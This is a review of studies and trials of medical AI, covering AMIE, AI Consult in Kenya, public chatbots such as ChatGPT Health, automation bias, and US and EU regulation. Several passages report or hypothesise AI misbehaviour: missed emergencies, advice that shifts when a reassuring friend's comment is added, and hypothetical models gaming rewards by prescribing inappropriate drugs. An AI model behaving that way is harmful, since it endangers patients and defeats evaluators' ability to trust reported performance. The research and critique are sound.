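Peter Brodeur, who led the o1-preview study, also led the first trial of AMIE in a clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients who had booked urgent visits at a Boston primary care practice. Up to five days before the visit, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE, which asked about their symptoms and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The clinician received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a treatment plan, which the researchers did not show to the patient or the clinician.

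A supervising physician watched every conversation live through a shared screen and had to stop it if anyone was in immediate danger, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Supervisors never stopped a conversation, but they stepped in three times, once to check for a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. They talked to every patient afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed, so no patient relied on AMIE alone.

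The study enrolled only patients who clinic staff had already decided did not need emergency care, and it excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the practice's urgent patients in general. AMIE sent nobody to an emergency department, so the study doesn't show whether it would recognise an emergency in a real patient. This gap is important because ResidencyRL's model still missed red flags in nearly a third of its adversarial cases.

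### AMIE's diagnoses and plans

Two patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read the medical records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 patients (90%). The match was among the top three for 73 patients and first for 55 (56%).

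A test had confirmed the final diagnosis for only 46 patients. The other 52 diagnoses rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE got credit for agreement it had helped to produce. AMIE scored somewhat higher on these 52 patients, but the difference was not significant and their complaints may have been easier to diagnose. Some influence is plausible, because 57% of clinicians who returned a survey and had been able to read the material thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

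Physicians also rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses and plans, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans significantly more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

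The researchers cut each pair of lists to the same length, so AMIE couldn't gain from listing more conditions, as o1-preview could. Hiding the source worked less well, as the raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. With only 98 patients, the study could have missed a moderate difference in quality.

AMIE kept a running list of diagnoses with probabilities, and its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether the final list was right or wrong. Outside a simulator, an uncertainty credit like the one Murphy and Saenz tested, if based on the model's own estimate, could therefore reward a model just as much for becoming confident in the wrong diagnosis as in the right one.

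A feasibility study tests whether a procedure works well enough to justify a larger trial. In this one, 100 of the 114 patients who started a conversation with AMIE finished it, and clinicians mostly found the summary helpful. However, in 27% of the surveys, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the material before the visit. Every patient used AMIE, so without a comparison group the study could not show whether it led to better or faster diagnoses.

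### What zero events in 100 patients rules out

If each conversation has a probability *p* of needing to be stopped, the probability of 100 conversations without a stop is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. In general, after *n* patients with no events, the upper 95% bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*.

| Patients without an event | Highest rate still compatible |
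|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study. If AMIE had talked to all of those patients, a 3% rate would have meant more than 40 stopped conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but 100 patients are too few to tell. The 3% bound also applies only to patients like those in the study, and it doesn't cover harms that didn't lead to a stop. For example, a supervisor may not notice during the conversation that AMIE has failed to consider a dangerous disease.

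### AI Consult: a second check on clinicians

Clinical officers, who train for three years plus a one-year internship, provide most primary care in Kenya. An early version of Penda's tool gave them advice only when they clicked a button, and they used it in about 60% of visits. Penda and OpenAI studied a later version, which runs in the background, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks the record so far. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell signals advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

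Penda randomly gave half of the clinical officers in each of 15 Nairobi clinics access to the tool. The 57 officers with access and 49 without handled nearly 40,000 visits in early 2025. Physicians rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which group they came from. The table covers the main study period. The error rates are calculated from the reductions and the numbers of visits.

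| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41) | 11 |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18) | 14 |

These reductions are useful, but the raters judged that about half of the visits with AI Consult still contained a treatment error. The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error, with a kappa of only 0.22 for treatment.

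A more serious concern is that the physicians judged the notes and not the visits. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study notes were about 600 characters long with it and 490 without it. Some care may have looked better because clinicians described it more fully. GPT-4.1 found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the physicians' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that satisfy a language model, which would be a human version of reward hacking.

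The tool also needed a good deal of support from managers. In the first month, clinicians using it left red warnings unresolved about as often as the control group, where the tool ran without showing its warnings, and the drop in diagnostic errors was not significant. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of their visits that ended with a red warning fell to 20%, while the control group's share stayed around 40%.

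Patients in the AI group did not clearly do better. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the control group, but the difference was not significant and only about 39% of patients answered. Patients' behaviour was a poor guide to the quality of care. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. A model rewarded for keeping patients from going elsewhere could learn to prescribe inappropriate medication.

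Penda's safety reports included one death in each group. In the control group, a young adult with chest pain died after AI Consult had produced red warnings that the clinician couldn't see. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warning. The reviewers found no case where the tool's advice caused harm.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

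A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes followed within days, this time with funding from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians who didn't know the patient's group decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

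Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial didn't show a benefit. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more.

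The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the largest clinic, for example, the AI group had 1,088 patients and the control group 401. An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
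| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI group does better in each clinic but worse overall, because more of its patients come from the clinic with sicker people.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. The odds of reviewers agreeing more strongly that a diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. But the trial found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use or in the treatment of high blood pressure, so it is again unclear how much the care itself changed. AI Consult lowered spending on antibiotics by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

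The trial was designed to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Rare harms are even harder to study. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital, or roughly 0.4% and 0.3%. A trial would need about 110,000 patients to reliably detect a difference of that size, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 100,000. They call the assistance "safe" in their abstract, but caution later in the paper that the trial can't establish that care with AI Consult is as safe as care without it.

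Individual patients may still have benefited. A clinical officer in Nairobi told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the defect. Cases like this can matter a great deal without visibly changing the average outcome across thousands of patients, most of whom recover anyway.

Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, both of chatbots. One chatbot was for primary care, and the other was meant to ease the move from primary care to a specialist. Brodeur and colleagues describe research in which a language model's questions before a specialist visit had benefits other than better health. The visit was more efficient, and the care seemed better coordinated.

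### From an accurate model to a healthier patient

A model's accuracy, the accuracy of a doctor using it, and the benefit to the patient are different measurements. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, an American trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), GPT-4 scored high on written cases but barely improved the scores of the physicians who used it. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians' notes improved, but the trial couldn't show that patients did better.

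Some of the potential benefit is lost at each step between spotting a mistake and successfully treating the patient. Suppose treatment would normally fail for 20 of 1,000 patients, and clinicians' mistakes cause 10 of those failures. If the tool spots eight of the mistakes, clinicians act on five of the warnings, and the new treatment works for three of those five patients, failures fall from 20 to 17. The tool would have caught 80% of the mistakes but prevented only 15% of all failures.

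In the Kenyan trial, expert reviewers examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 20% of cases, partly followed it in 57% and ignored it in 23%. Korom and colleagues argue that putting models to use is now a bigger obstacle than improving them, and these figures support this. But if clinicians followed advice more readily, they would also follow more of the 4% of warnings that reviewers considered unsafe or inappropriate.

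### When doctors follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

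| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A real system might make fewer mistakes, or mistakes that are easier to spot.

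Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Its advice was free of errors for one group and contained serious errors, inserted by the researchers, for the other. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

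AI assistance helped much more in other trials. LUMS, a university in Lahore, reports that physicians in Pakistan who used GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for those who used conventional resources. All 58 participants had received training in AI. The gain was 28 points, compared with two in the American trial. Training may explain part of the difference, but the American physicians also had less room to improve, since they scored 74% without AI.

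How much a model helps also seems to depend on the doctor's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. The doctors who benefit most from such a tool may therefore be the least able to recognise its mistakes.

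Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. If a correct suggestion raises a doctor's accuracy by 10 points and a wrong one lowers it by 50, the advice helps only when fewer than one suggestion in six is wrong. This calculation treats all errors alike, though one missed heart attack could outweigh many small improvements. The calculation also suggests that developers should measure how doctors respond to the model's mistakes, which they can't learn by testing the model alone.

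### Losing skill, or learning from the tool

A doctor who relies on AI may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence, which Agweyu and colleagues cite as a reason for concern, comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced it and in about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the drop. The AI highlighted growths on a screen, which is a very different task from discussing a diagnosis.

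AI Consult may instead have taught clinicians to make fewer mistakes. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record got a red warning on the tool's first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. Clinicians may also have learned which details to write down to avoid a warning. Penda could test whether their care had improved by switching the tool off for some experienced users and having physicians observe their consultations instead of rating their notes.

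## Medical chatbots used by the public, and the rules that apply

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health have nobody checking the answer. In contrast, a physician watched every conversation patients had with AMIE, and AI Consult's advice went to clinicians. OpenAI says more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT for health information (Riddle, 2026, *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*). *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said that deciding whether to see a doctor was a major reason.

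### The Oxford study

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people without medical training use medical advice from chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to imagine being the patient, choose what to do and name the conditions they had considered. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service's. Everyone else talked to one of three models.

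| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

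The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming a relevant condition (1.76 times the odds) and about as good at choosing what to do. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The fall from about 95% for models working alone to under 35% for people using them probably overstates the loss. An answer counted as correct if it included one correct condition, and a model working alone could list many, while participants named only 1.33 on average. But the control group answered under the same rule as the chatbot users, so this doesn't explain why the control group did better.

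The conversations failed partly because participants left out information the model needed. This happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Small differences in wording also changed the model's advice. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

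Second, participants couldn't tell which suggestions were good. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How well they did on a scenario did not predict how well people did on it. ResidencyRL's simulated patients follow much more detailed instructions, but these findings are still a reason to doubt any safety result that rests on simulated patients alone.

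The experiment ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are old. OpenAI told Riddle that it has since corrected some of the problems. Newer models know more medicine, but it matters more whether they are better at getting information out of people, because lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem in this experiment.

### SymptomAI: a chatbot that interviews its users

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, tested this on Fitbit app users with real symptoms. It randomly assigned them to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini, and 13,917 users completed at least one conversation between June 2025 and April 2026. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, let users decide what to mention. Two versions asked the standard questions that medical students learn, such as when the pain began and what makes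 it worse. The other two chose their own questions but had to keep asking for several turns.

The chatbot was counted as accurate if its top five diagnoses included the one the participant later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the basic one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, but the difference was not significant. Better instructions can therefore fix part of the problem that Bean and colleagues found, without further training.

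Breda and colleagues also gave the transcripts of 517 conversations to clinicians, who wrote their own lists of diagnoses. Other clinicians graded these lists and SymptomAI's without knowing where each had come from. The odds ratio was 2.56 in SymptomAI's favour, so when only one of the two lists was right, it was SymptomAI's about 72% of the time. The clinicians couldn't ask the patients anything, so this comparison of how well each side read a transcript doesn't show how well each would have handled the patient.

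The diagnoses used to score the chatbot are also unreliable. Only 1,228 participants (9%) reported one, and nobody checked their reports against medical records. Because they had seen the chatbot's list first, some may have mentioned it to their doctor or remembered the diagnosis that matched it, and either would raise the score. The study also didn't measure whether the chatbot sent the right people to hospital.

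### ChatGPT Health's advice in emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had said the problem was nothing serious, and collected 960 responses. The service ran on GPT-5-mini in its thinking mode and had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department now.

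Three physicians, all authors of the study, independently decided the correct urgency using clinical guidelines and their own expertise. They agreed closely (kappa 0.90), though one of them had selected the guidelines that all three used.

In the result that made headlines, ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%). Those responses came from only four cases, which described two conditions with and without test results. A separate check covered four textbook emergencies.

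| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 16 | 5 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 16 | 0 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 128 | 0 |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The main result of 51.6% excludes the textbook cases. Including them would have lowered the rate to 17%, so 51.6% is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The study shows a particular weakness with patients who are not yet in obvious danger but could soon get much worse. In the asthma case, the model identified a sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

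Two other findings are based on more cases. In borderline cases, the recommended urgency changed in 13.3% of responses when the message included a comment such as a friend's reassurance, and in 3.3% when it did not. A suicide helpline banner appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms, and in none when it also gave normal blood test results.

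According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health by sending a single message, as in the test. It said the product is built for conversations in which users add details in reply to questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues think the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users give less complete information.

### How much depends on the format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) partly tested OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the same cases, without the variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in Australia. The table gives under-triage rates for the same four emergency cases.

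| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage in the rewritten cases had advised something like being seen the same day. The scale has no option between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so the judges put these answers in the less urgent category, which makes free text look much worse. Of all the free-text answers to the rewritten cases, 60% made the advice conditional, for example telling the patient to go to hospital if a glucose reading was high. A physician who reviewed a sample disagreed with some of the original labels, including the one for the asthma attack.

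This doesn't clear ChatGPT Health, which chose "24 to 48 hours" in the original test. But requiring a model to answer with a letter can misrepresent its advice. In an earlier experiment by the same team, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency option for an asthma attack in 25 attempts, yet recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want a test in which the patient's answers to the model's questions are written in advance. That would meet OpenAI's objection without relying on a simulated patient.

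Newer tests found lower rates of under-triage, though on different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, GPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of the time, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recognised all five emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. Five cases are too few to rule out a high miss rate, since a chatbot that misses 45% of emergencies would still recognise all five about one time in 20.

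### Missed emergencies and missing doctors

The case against releasing medical chatbots to the public is that one can talk somebody out of going to hospital, with no clinician there to catch the mistake. Adam Rodman, a senior author on the o1-preview study, told Riddle that people shouldn't use AI to triage emergencies, though he recommends using it before or after seeing a doctor.

The case for releasing medical chatbots is that the alternative is often no advice. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, told Riddle that the advice is "substantially better than nothing", and better than what a relative would say. According to OpenAI figures in Digital Health Insights, about 70% of health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places over 30 minutes from a hospital. Keeping a useful tool off the market also harms people, but that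 harm is harder to see because nobody records the patients who would have gone to hospital if a chatbot had told them to.

The two sides disagree mostly about what people would do without a chatbot. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency, and on their own 600 would go to hospital and 400 would wait. If the chatbot persuades 100 of the 400 to go and 60 of the 600 to stay at home, 640 people go, so it has helped overall. If it still persuades 100 to go but persuades 150 to stay at home, only 550 go. Testing the chatbot without users doesn't show how many people it would persuade either way.

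Bean and colleagues' experiment found no significant difference between the decisions of people who used a chatbot and those of a control group. But the control group could consult a good public health website, and nobody was really ill. The benefit could be larger for people with poor alternatives. Excessive caution is also expensive for people without good insurance. ChatGPT Health told patients to see a doctor in 64.8% of the cases that needed only home care, although it sent none of them to an emergency department.

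### What developers should show before release

A developer should first show that untrained people make better decisions with the chatbot than with whatever they use now. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before public release, and their own experiment is a reasonable template. Such a test would cost little compared with training a model.

A test of a medical chatbot should report results for emergencies separately and cover many different conditions. If a chatbot handles 300 different emergencies without a miss, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran four cases 16 times each, which measures how consistent the model is but not how it handles other emergencies. The test should also count needless referrals, since a chatbot could otherwise get a perfect score by sending everyone to hospital.

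Test results for a chatbot apply only to the version tested. Developers change models often, sometimes without changing the product's name, so they would have to repeat at least the emergency test cases after each update. Rare harms will only show up after release, and finding them requires someone to track what happens to users.

### Where US rules place a chatbot

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January, explains which software the agency considers excluded. According to a summary by the CITI Program, the software must not analyse images or signals, must work from recognised medical information, must support the clinician's decision instead of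 driving it, and must let the clinician see the reasons for its advice. Software that advises patients or their caregivers generally still counts as a device. The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that the new guidance keeps many of the FDA's earlier policies and is not a fundamental deregulation.

Whether a medical chatbot counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use such tools for triage despite these disclaimers, and that the tools may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

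On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and requested feedback on it (FDA, 2026). According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the FDA notes that a conversation can drift from giving information to telling the patient what to do, and asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes the advice any less directive.

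Under the paper's approach, the level of scrutiny would depend on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Developers might have to pass a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* adds that the tests might cover whether a device recognises urgent situations, the skill at issue in the ChatGPT Health study.

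The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This could get useful tools to patients sooner, but it works only if the monitoring detects harm. When a patient at home follows bad advice, the developer may never hear about it.

None of this is binding yet. The FDA received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part measure of risk but warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that formal guidance is still to come. It names two generative AI products that in 2026 received the FDA's "breakthrough" status,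 which speeds up review but isn't approval. Both draft chest X-ray reports for a radiologist to check.

### Utah's automated prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The state relaxed its usual rules for the trial. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone.

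Prescription renewal is a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and many patients just need more of it. The danger is to the few patients whose condition has changed, for example because their kidneys are failing. In Murphy and Saenz's simulated refill task, rewarding only the final decision raised the model's average score but made it worse with high-risk patients. Even if physicians find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%.

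### The European Union, and who asks about the reward

In the European Union, software intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is a medical device and usually needs an independent body's assessment before sale. As in the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker says it is for. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such devices as high-risk, which adds duties on data, human oversight and monitoring after release. Those duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay of up to a year. As of February 2026, OpenAI had not offered ChatGPT Health in the EU (Pye, 2026, *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*).

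Of these rules, the AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to explain how they built a model's reward. A high-risk system's technical documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise for. Makers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, and must give the documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. But a company could probably comply with a short description of its reward, and the Act doesn't require anyone to check whether the reward favours long answers or lets good points make up for a dangerous error. According to National Law Review's summary, the FDA's proposals concern how a device performs, not how its developer trained it.

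Both the US and EU rules cover updates to approved devices. The FDA requires a new review for significant changes, and its discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers should also monitor the general model underneath their product, which another company may change without warning. The EU's AI Act will require monitoring throughout a high-risk system's life and a new assessment after a substantial change, unless the first assessment already covered that change. A chatbot that its maker presents as a source of general information can fall outside both sets of device rules.

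### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice, helped some plan killings and offered instructions to children considering suicide. Later that month, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a group of state attorneys general was investigating the company. OpenAI said it was cooperating and took their concerns seriously.

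Florida's suit relies on consumer protection law, so it depends on what OpenAI told the public, and the court doesn't have to decide whether ChatGPT is a medical device. A disclaimer that helps keep a product outside the FDA's rules may be less useful against a claim that the company's advertising gave the opposite impression.

Private plaintiffs have to connect the chatbot's advice to an injury. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that a man named Scott asked GPT-4o about tenderness in his groin and whether he should go to hospital, and that the model called the tenderness "not something dangerous" hours before a life-threatening emergency. No court has ruled on these claims. To win, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that he would have gone to hospital without that answer, and that going sooner would have changed what happened.
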